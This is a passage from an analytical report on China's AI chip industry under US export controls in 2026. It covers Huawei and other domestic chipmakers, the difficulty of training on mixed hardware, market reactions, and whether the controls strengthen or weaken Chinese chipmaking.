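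Alibaba and Baidu, which makes chips under the name Kunlunxin, have an advantage because they own large cloud businesses that can use the chips they design. In September 2026 Alibaba's chief executive called the company's new Zhenwu V900 the "most powerful" AI chip in China, Chan reported. This is Alibaba's own claim, and the chip's rated performance would not show how well it trains a large model. Hygon, Moore Threads, MetaX and Enflame also sell AI chips.

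Most of these companies design chips but have no factories, so the November rule is a threat to them as well as an opportunity. BIS tightened the conditions under which foreign factories and packaging companies can serve designers it hasn't approved. An industry analyst told Yicai Global that designers with enough orders might still have to reconsider when they could get factory capacity and how much (*Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls*, 2026).

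The companies say they are coping. Biren has replaced foreign components and services with domestic ones or its own, and has its chips made and packaged in China. Iluvatar and Enflame said on 20 November that production was going to plan and that they were working with Chinese suppliers. But any designer that leaves TSMC will have to compete with Huawei for capacity in SMIC's nearly full factories.

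Demand for AI services in China is strong. Average use reached about 500 trillion tokens a day in June 2026, nearly four times the level of December 2025, according to *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands* (Chen, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times.

### Why different chips don't make one training cluster

A lab can't replace a cluster of 50,000 Ascends by buying 10,000 chips from each of five makers, because in pre-training, chips normally can't begin the next step until all of them have combined their results.

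If a cluster has 5,000 fast chips and 5,000 that are half as fast, and each gets the same amount of work, the fast chips spend half their time waiting. The cluster then does no more than the fast chips could do alone. Engineers can give the slow chips less work, but they have to find the right division for each type of operation and adjust it when the software changes.

The chips also need to exchange data quickly. Each maker designs its links and communication software for its own products, so data going from one make to another has to take a slower route through the ordinary network. This is a serious handicap when communication can already take half of the total time.

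A lab that combined the Ascend 910C with newer chips that support 8-bit floating-point numbers would have to either convert the data repeatedly or train everything in 16-bit numbers and lose much of the newer chips' speed. Engineers would also need to write and test the model's kernels for every make of chip, and an error on one make could spoil the results of all the others.

Cunningham found limited public evidence of anyone training a single model across chips from several makers. Software such as SenseTime's SenseCore and the Shanghai AI Laboratory's DeepLink can assign separate jobs to different hardware. FlagOS, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, supports 35 chips from 21 manufacturers, according to the South Korean news article *美 반도체 규제 맞선 中⋯자국산 칩으로 AI 개발 가속* (iNews24, 2026). Developers can write a model once and run it on any of these chips, which is easier than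 making the chips work together on the same training step.

Inference mostly avoids the problem, since each copy of a model can run on one make of chip. More than ten Chinese chipmakers had chips ready to run SenseTime's SenseNova Loop-9B when it came out on 17 November. If the name refers to 9 billion parameters, the weights take up about 18 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter and fit on a single chip, so this was a fairly easy test. Z.ai makes the more impressive claim that it ran GLM-5.3-Flash on 100,000 Chinese chips before the formal release and processed 62 trillion tokens. Chen presents this as evidence of training on domestic chips, but the workload described is inference.

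Chinese companies seem to prefer uniform clusters for training. China Telecom, a state-owned operator, pre-trained its 285-billion-parameter Xing 4.1 Preview on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs, and raised throughput by 15% to 30% by fitting the model and training system to the chip. Xing is much smaller than Meituan's LongCat-2.0, but it is a more direct example of large-scale pre-training on Ascend because LongCat's chips remain unidentified.

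### CXMT's listing and its customers

CXMT listed its shares in Shanghai in late July 2026, and they rose nearly 500% on the first day. The newsletter that carried Cunningham's analysis valued the company at about 500 billion yuan and called it the largest listed in mainland China. These claims can't both be right, because several state banks are worth more than a trillion yuan, so this report does not rely on the valuation.

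CXMT received only the issue price for its shares, so the gain from the first-day jump went to the investors who bought at that price. A high share price does help a company raise money later, because it can sell fewer new shares for the same amount.

After CXMT's listing plans became public, ByteDance signed a $7 billion supply agreement with the company. Tencent already had a long-term deal. Such contracts can help a memory maker justify new factories. The memory isn't necessarily for AI processors, because ordinary servers need a lot of it too.

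CXMT is strongest in ordinary memory. China's share of the world memory-chip market rose from 0.6% to 5% in four years, mostly because of CXMT, according to MERICS. In September 2026 the company announced mass production of its fifth-generation memory technology and two new LPDDR5X chips, as Ma reported in *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (2026). The new memory could help with processors like the Ascend 950PR, if that processor does use something close to LPDDR, but high-bandwidth memory is much harder to make.

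### Share prices in November

Investors began to favour Chinese chipmakers over the labs that depend on Nvidia before BIS had published anything. On Friday 13 November, the day after Jensen Huang resigned, shares in Z.ai and MiniMax fell heavily. Cambricon was heading for a weekly gain of about 22% and Hygon for 7%, according to a Reuters story carried by The Economic Times.

The resignation explains little of Cambricon's gain, since the shares were up only 1.2% by lunchtime that Friday. Most of the rise came earlier in the week, while the scandal was developing and investors could already expect tighter controls.

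The fall in the labs' shares fits what their executives have said about chips. MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, said in December that a lack of computing power had been the biggest constraint on developing its M4 model, which he rated 50 out of 100.

After the rule came out, chipmakers no longer seemed certain to benefit. Shares in Biren, Iluvatar, MetaX and Moore Threads fell, and on 25 November all but Moore Threads reached their lowest prices since listing. Investors may have worried about the companies' access to factories.

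Five days later, on 30 November, shares in four other companies rose by the daily limit of 20%: a packaging-materials supplier, a maker of lithography equipment, a packaging company and Huafeng Technology, which makes connectors for Ascend systems. An investment director told Yicai Global that the market expected monthly capacity for the Ascend 950 and 960 to grow from tens of thousands to more than 100,000, or even several hundred thousand.

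Part of that expectation is unremarkable. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 includes 1.07 million chips of the 950 series:

1.07 million ÷ 12 ≈ 89,000 a month

An increase to just over 100,000 would therefore be modest. Several hundred thousand a month would be a huge change, and Huawei would need far more memory than Epoch AI thinks Chinese factories can supply.

Share prices reflect what investors expect companies to earn, which can differ from what factories will produce. In a shortage, a chipmaker can earn more by raising prices, without making more chips. Share prices also respond to news unrelated to China's access to Nvidia chips. Shares in two Chinese makers of optical equipment, for example, fell on 13 November partly because Washington was considering a ban on imports of their products.

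### What China still buys from abroad

When Biren says its chips are made in China, it means Chinese factories make and package them. Those factories still depend on foreign machines. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which SMIC can't buy.

SMIC began testing a Chinese immersion lithography machine in September 2025. Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai start-up, developed it to make 7-nanometre chips through multipatterning. Even if it works, it would replace ASML's older kind of machine, not its most advanced one. MERICS warns that years can pass between testing and volume production.

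Chip design software is another weak point. Designers need it to lay out billions of transistors and check that a factory can print them. *China's $50 Billion Chip Fund Switches Tack to Fight US Curbs* (Bloomberg, June 2025) reported that phase III of the Big Fund would concentrate on bottlenecks such as lithography and design software, and hold its investments for longer than the earlier phases had. None of the phase III deals that TrendForce listed in August 2026 was in either field, but the list covers only selected investments, so there may be others.

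China's chip exports can be a misleading measure of its independence from foreign suppliers. They reached $216 billion in the first seven months of 2026, almost double the total for the same period of 2025. But much of this output is made with older technology, and a memory shortage raises the value of exports even if the number of chips stays the same. In 2024, China's chip imports were worth about twice its exports.

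Zhu Feng, an international relations scholar at Nanjing University, told Ng that China, however determined, could not match Nvidia, TSMC or SK Hynix in the short term.

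## Whether export controls strengthen China's chip industry

Many experts argued in November 2026 that the American curbs would hurt Chinese AI labs at first but strengthen Chinese chipmakers in the long run. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. The curbs cut the labs' access to Nvidia chips.
2. The labs therefore turn to Chinese chips.
3. Their orders and engineering feedback improve those chips.
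4. Chinese factories can expand to meet the demand.
5. Without the curbs, all this would have happened more slowly or not at all.

If every premise of the argument is true, the curbs will leave China with a stronger chip industry than it would have had without them. There is good evidence that labs are losing Nvidia chips and that Chinese companies are ordering more domestic ones. The argument is much weaker on whether factories can respond to the extra demand and how much of the growth would have happened anyway.

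### Who makes the argument

Deccan Chronicle attributes the argument only to "experts", but Agence France-Presse named some of its sources in a story earlier that month. One was Poe Zhao, founder of the publication Hello China Tech. According to China Money Network, Zhao said Nvidia chips still made top-level AI work easier but were "no longer the only path". Tan Kong Yam, an emeritus professor of economics in Singapore, told Kok and colleagues that the most important lesson for China was to avoid depending on the goodwill of American business leaders.

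Rui Ma, the founder of Tech Buzz China, told the Associated Press that the scandal over Jensen Huang "only adds urgency" to an effort that was already a strategic priority. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told Ng that tighter controls would strengthen the camp in China that favours domestic chips. Wu advises China's foreign ministry, which opposes the curbs, so Wu has a reason to predict that they will backfire.

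Huang has made the argument for much longer. In 2025 he said that export controls had given Chinese companies "the spirit, the energy and the government support" to develop faster, DW reported. By May 2026 he thought Nvidia had "largely conceded" China to Huawei, according to eWeek's *Jensen Huang* (2026). He wants Nvidia to be allowed to sell more chips in China, which would also earn the company a lot of money.

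### From Nvidia to Chinese chips

The November rule reduced access to Nvidia chips even before existing rentals needed a licence. Kok and colleagues report that bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would have served ByteDance. At least two of Nvidia's server partners also suspended deliveries to customers in Southeast Asia.

Beijing has also contributed to Chinese labs' shortage of Nvidia chips by withholding approval for about 600,000 H200s. These have roughly the computing power of 600,000 H100s, more than half of what Chinese companies were expected to have in overseas data centres at the end of 2026. Defenders of the argument can reply that Beijing might have let the chips in if it had trusted Washington to keep selling them. Wu told Ng that the United States "can tighten restrictions at any time". The defenders' explanation may well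 be right, but the cause would then be years of American policy, of which the November rule is only the latest part.

Chinese companies are also turning to domestic chips, as the new budgets at Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance show. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told Tao that companies planning to use H200s for inference would have to change their plans, and that a long halt in shipments could speed up the move to Chinese chips. Chen Jing of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute said Ascend and Cambricon chips could already handle many inference tasks. Both were speaking to a state-run newspaper, but their view fits the evidence that inference is the easiest work to move to Chinese chips.

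Chinese labs don't seem eager to switch to Huawei Ascend. When they feared new curbs in early November, they first looked for more Nvidia chips to rent. A lab that loses its Nvidia chips could also train less instead of switching.

Chinese labs' reluctance to leave Nvidia supports the argument that the curbs backfire by strengthening China's chip industry. The curbs would have changed little if labs had been moving to Ascend by choice, but labs that prefer Nvidia and switch only because they have to are customers Huawei gained from the curbs.

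### The feedback loop between labs and Huawei

Epoch AI attributes much of Nvidia's software advantage to its work with frontier AI companies, which push its chips to their limits and discover problems that ordinary users never encounter. Nvidia fixes these problems in software and considers them when designing its next chips.

Chinese labs could do the same for Huawei. Suppose a lab trains a new model on Ascends and finds that the chips spend much of their time waiting for data. The lab's engineers trace the delay to a slow kernel, and Huawei writes a faster one for CANN, which helps every other company that uses the same operation. Huawei also learns early what kinds of models its customers are building, so it can design a later chip to suit them. With better chips, the lab can train a more ambitious model, which exposes new problems for Huawei to fix.

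Epoch AI gives two reasons why this might work well in China. Labs that are short of chips have a strong incentive to get the most out of each one. They may also be more willing than closed Western labs to tell the chipmaker how their models work, since many publish their models anyway and want a strong domestic supplier.

Huawei has worked hard to start this feedback loop. Blablová and Rahman reported in 2025 that it was sending teams of engineers to Baidu, Tencent and the speech-recognition company iFlytek to help them move their training code from CUDA to CANN. According to Epoch AI, Huawei has also committed tens of thousands of chips to outside developers. That should bring in more feedback, but it leaves Huawei fewer chips to sell.

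Epoch AI nevertheless calls the loop "still nascent", because CANN remains years behind CUDA and Chinese labs still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them. When DeepSeek tried to train R2 on Huawei chips, for example, the run failed even though Huawei had sent engineers to help. Huawei also had little earlier experience to draw on. Blablová and Rahman found that more than 90% of 130 notable Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 were trained on Western hardware. The first reportedly trained entirely on Chinese chips, iFlytek's Spark 3.5, came out only in January 2024.

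There has been progress since. CANN supported DeepSeek's V4 on the day of its release, and China Telecom has pre-trained a fairly large model on Ascends. iNews24 reports that ByteDance has pre-trained a model called Seed-OSS on Chinese chips, but doesn't name the chips.

Not all of this work improves Huawei's products. China Telecom got part of its extra speed by fitting its model to the chip. MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, said his company had redesigned its whole system, from the model's architecture to the hardware, to use less computing power. When a lab works around a weakness in the chip, the next customer may run into the same weakness. But the lab then has a model and tools built for Chinese hardware, so the curbs could give it a reason to stay with that hardware even if Nvidia chips become available again.

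Feedback could be worth a lot while chips are scarce. Suppose better software raised the utilisation of Ascends in training from 30% to 40%. For that kind of work, Huawei's estimated 2026 output would then be worth a third more:

880,000 × (40 ÷ 30) ≈ 1.17 million H100-equivalents

The gain of about 290,000 is more than twice what Epoch AI expects Huawei to get in 2026 from all its chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory. But a lab can make this kind of gain only a few times, because utilisation can't exceed 100% and even well-run Nvidia clusters stay far below that.

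Improvements to the chips themselves will take longer. Huawei must have nearly finished designing the Ascend 960DT, which is due in early 2027, so the earliest chip that a lab switching now could influence is probably the 970, planned for 2028.

### Extra orders when supply is short

Huawei couldn't meet Chinese demand for Ascends even in September 2026, when labs could still rent Nvidia chips abroad. This seriously weakens the argument that the curbs backfire. For example, if Huawei can get enough memory for only 320,000 Ascend 950DTs in a year, and customers already want 500,000, then doubling the orders to a million won't increase production. Huawei will still make 320,000, and buyers will wait longer and pay more.

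The best argument that export controls strengthen China's chip industry is that high prices and long waiting lists pay for new factories, and contracts like ByteDance's with CXMT make building them less risky. Demand could plausibly have this effect after several years, but only if the extra money reaches Chinese factories. If Huawei's customers have to buy smuggled South Korean memory at several times last year's price, much of that money goes to smugglers and dealers.

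Factories need machines as well as money. SMIC reported capacity equivalent to about 1.12 million eight-inch wafers a month at the end of September, according to Tao, up roughly 10% from about 1.02 million a year earlier. These figures cover all SMIC's processes, most of which have nothing to do with AI. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms expert whom Tao interviewed, said China had expanded its capacity for mainstream chips but that the most advanced lithography machines remained a bottleneck.

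The supply of high-bandwidth memory should loosen over time. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to more than triple its wafer starts for this memory between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028. But that forecast predates the remote-access rule, so growth in line with it wouldn't show that the rule had any effect. If CXMT grew much faster than forecast, that would be stronger evidence that the curbs had sped it up.

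Extra orders would start to raise Huawei's output once it could make more chips than its customers would want if they were free to rent Nvidia's. The orders would then use capacity that would otherwise sit idle. Huawei may be years from that point. Using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, it could make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, well below the 2.8 million that Chinese companies had been expected to have abroad by the end of 2027.

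### What would have happened without the curbs

Beijing set its 2030 goal for its chip industry in 2014, and its 2017 AI plan listed hardware as one of the country's weak points. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* cites an estimate by the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, that Chinese state support from 2014 through 2030 totals well over $150 billion.

Wu told Ng that China was committed to developing its own chips whether Washington relaxed its restrictions or tightened them. If so, the curbs have contributed little to China's progress, and Huang's remedy wouldn't work very well, because Beijing would keep building up Huawei even while Chinese companies bought from Nvidia.

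Defenders of the backfire argument can reasonably reply that the government already had the plan and the money, and the controls gave it willing customers. The government's ambitions alone had not persuaded Chinese labs to switch, and they kept training almost everything on Nvidia chips for a decade after 2014. DW similarly says the 2022 restrictions pushed Beijing to speed up its pursuit of a goal it already had.

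It is very hard to say how much export controls have sped up the growth of China's chip industry. *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, a paper from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), gives three reasons why Chinese companies buy domestic versions of older kinds of chips. They want protection against future controls, the government pushes them to, and the domestic chips have become more competitive. A company can have all three reasons at once, and sales figures don't show how much each one mattered. In these older technologies, Chinese capacity grew four times as fast as world demand between 2014 and 2025. The main American controls targeted advanced chips, so this growth suggests that China can build a large chip industry even when its companies can still buy foreign chips. This evidence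 is limited, because fear of future controls also influenced the buyers.

CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* uses China's rise in solar panels and electric cars to warn against judging controls by anecdote. It argues that China can become dominant in an industry without facing Western export controls, so Huawei's growth under controls doesn't prove that they caused it. The paper doesn't claim that controls would have prevented China's rise in solar panels and electric cars. The outcome also depends on how complex the technology is, how advanced the target country already was and how well governments enforce the rules.

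Loosening the controls may not undo their effect. After Washington abruptly reversed some restrictions in 2025, a Taipei Times (2025) commentary argued that the reversal itself would push China towards self-reliance, because it showed that the United States could impose such measures with almost no warning. *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* reported that Beijing was already encouraging companies to buy domestic chips by the time Trump agreed to the H200 sales, which gives this argument some support. Huang's argument might therefore be a poor guide to policy in 2026 even if it was right in 2022.

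### Weaker chips and a more independent industry

A "stronger" chip industry can mean that China's chips have improved or that it can make more of them without foreign help. Ascend's history looks very different on these two measures.

Nvidia's A100 of 2020 was only about 1.2 times as fast as the first Ascend 910 in 16-bit arithmetic, according to specifications that Blablová and Rahman collected. TSMC made that Ascend, but Huawei then lost legal access to TSMC. By 2022 Nvidia's H100 was 2.6 times as fast as the Ascend 910B, and in 2025 the B300 was about 3.3 times as fast as the 910C. Nvidia would have improved in any case, and Huawei might have fallen behind even with TSMC's help, but the gap widened when one would expect it to narrow if sanctions made Huawei's chips better.

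The controls clearly held back Biren, a Chinese competitor to Nvidia. On paper, its 2022 chip, the BR100, was slightly faster than Nvidia's H100, but Biren never made it in large quantities because the controls cut the company off from TSMC's wafers.

The controls on chip manufacturing made Chinese chips slower and scarcer by cutting off access to TSMC, while the controls on Nvidia's sales gave Chinese chipmakers more customers. People who credit "export controls" with Huawei's success often mean only the controls on Nvidia's sales.

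Tech Policy Press's *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* accepts that the controls have caused delays and forced companies to use less capable technology, but argues that "delays are not the same as strategic success" if China ends up with a self-sustaining industry. As evidence, it cites better Chinese models, domestic chipmakers' growing market share and a large amount of unused computing power.

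None of this is strong evidence. Chinese labs built many of their best models with Nvidia chips, and some with help from American models' outputs. Computing power may be going unused in some places or on unpopular chips, but DeepSeek is waiting more than a year for new chips.

Market share can be an even more misleading measure of the industry's strength. If Nvidia sells 900 chips in a market and Chinese companies sell 100, the Chinese companies' share is 10%. If Nvidia leaves, their share rises to 100%, even if they make no more chips. TrendForce, which CSIS cites, expected Chinese companies to have half of the country's AI chip market in 2026. Their share could have risen that far mainly because buyers couldn't get Nvidia chips.

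### The case for tighter controls

Many in Washington want stricter export controls. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat who is expected to chair the Senate Banking Committee from January 2027, called Nvidia's decision to reinstate Jensen Huang "reckless" and said it made export control bills more urgent, according to *How Jensen Huang's Nvidia return could deepen US rift over China* (2026). Three Republican House committee chairmen said the reinstatement did not "erase the national security threats". Representative Michael McCaul, also a Republican, expects chip legislation to have bipartisan support in the next Congress.

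Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thinks Democrats want to investigate whether the White House interfered with regulators, while Republican hawks see a chance to get the tighter controls they already wanted. Democrats won both chambers in November, so they will be able to hold hearings as well as pass bills. Dominic Chiu of Eurasia Group, a risk consultancy, expects Congress and the White House to clash more openly in 2027 over how strictly to enforce the rules.

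The White House supports chip sales to China, but Kevin Hassett, Trump's economic adviser, said it would tighten controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached the country.

Shaoyu Yuan of New York University told the Associated Press that the hardware controls had slowed Chinese companies. This is the main answer to Huang from supporters of the controls. Epoch AI similarly concludes that the controls made it "far harder, slower, and more expensive" for Huawei to compete. Both claims are compatible with some extra growth in China's chip industry. Supporters can accept that growth if they think Chinese labs would gain more from Nvidia's chips than Huawei gains from new customers.

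The controls also have drawbacks for the United States. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* notes that American and allied companies have lost sales that would have helped pay for research. Their smaller presence in China has also reportedly made it harder for them to follow its chip industry, so Washington may get less warning if Huawei starts to catch up.

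### Controlling machines instead of chips

*The Limits of Chip Export Controls* concludes that controls can't stop every export of chip technology but could be effective for chipmaking equipment. Couriers can carry memory chips across a border in their luggage, but lithography machines are easier to control because they are enormous, come from very few manufacturers and need regular maintenance.

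Equipment controls also avoid the main problem that Huang describes, which is that banning Nvidia's chips gives Huawei customers. They limit what Huawei can make. A government could in principle allow sales of finished chips to China while banning sales of the machines used to make them. Chinese labs would then have less reason to buy Ascends, and Huawei would have fewer to sell, but the labs would get more computing power immediately.

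Washington seems to be moving towards tighter controls. The Senate's version of a defence bill would compel allies to match American restrictions on exports to Chinese chipmakers, the Associated Press reported. According to a Bloomberg caption carried by Deccan Chronicle, the United States was also considering further curbs on chipmaking equipment and AI memory.

Equipment controls could backfire in the same way as chip controls. Foreign Policy In Focus' *The Chip War With China Is Failing* argues that Chinese toolmakers have matured faster than Washington expected, and that SMIC has repeatedly pushed foreign machines past their rated limits. Chinese spending on chipmaking equipment rose more than 53% in early 2025, according to The Cipher Brief, even though overall investment in chips fell slightly.

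Chinese companies still can't make the most precise chipmaking machines, and Epoch AI doesn't expect that to change before about 2030. They keep buying foreign equipment where the rules allow it. Besi, a leading maker of machines for bonding one die onto another, got 27% of its sales from China in the first half of 2025 and 45% in the fourth quarter. Most of these machines are outside the controls, and Huawei needs them for its plan to stack logic dies. Some of the purchases may be stockpiling, and the figures don't show who the buyers were. Still, they suggest that Chinese chipmakers benefit now when a machine is left uncontrolled, and that controlling it gives Chinese toolmakers a market.

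### Three aims for export controls

Whether the curbs are working depends on which goal they are judged by. One goal is to slow Chinese AI now. According to DW, the Biden administration wanted to limit China's ability to develop technologies that could increase its military and financial strength.

Another purpose of export controls is to keep the American lead through the period when it matters most. Croucher (2026) argues in *Nvidia's China saga shows why America should sprint on AI* that the United States must not lose its edge when AI starts building AI. If AI systems do much of the research, a lab that is a few months ahead could use them to get further ahead. Croucher mainly wants faster American development, but the same reasoning supports slowing China down.

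A third aim is to prevent China from building a chip industry that can compete with America's and its allies'. Some facts count as a success for one aim and a failure for another:

| Fact | Slowing Chinese AI now | Keeping a lead through a decisive period | Preventing a rival chip industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot may need a year or more between major models | Success | Success if the period comes soon | Little bearing |
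| Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance move Nvidia budgets to Chinese chips | Success if they get less computing power | Depends on how fast the chips improve | Failure |
| Huawei produces less than 4% of Nvidia's computing power | Success | Success | Success so far |
| Chinese models trail American ones by three to six months | Mostly failure | Success only if a few months are enough | Little bearing |
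| Beijing holds back Nvidia's H200s | Success, though Beijing's own doing | Success if the period comes soon | Failure |

The second aim depends heavily on timing. If the decisive period comes in 2027 or 2028, Huawei will still be making a tiny fraction of Nvidia's computing power, and a stronger Chinese chip industry in the 2030s will arrive too late to affect the outcome. If it comes in 2035, the customers and experience Huawei is gaining now could matter more than Moonshot's months of delay.

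Limiting Huawei's sales and limiting Chinese labs' computing power can also require opposite policies. Selling H200s to Chinese labs can reduce orders for Ascends, as White House officials hoped, but it can also give the labs more computing power, which worried the Council on Foreign Relations.
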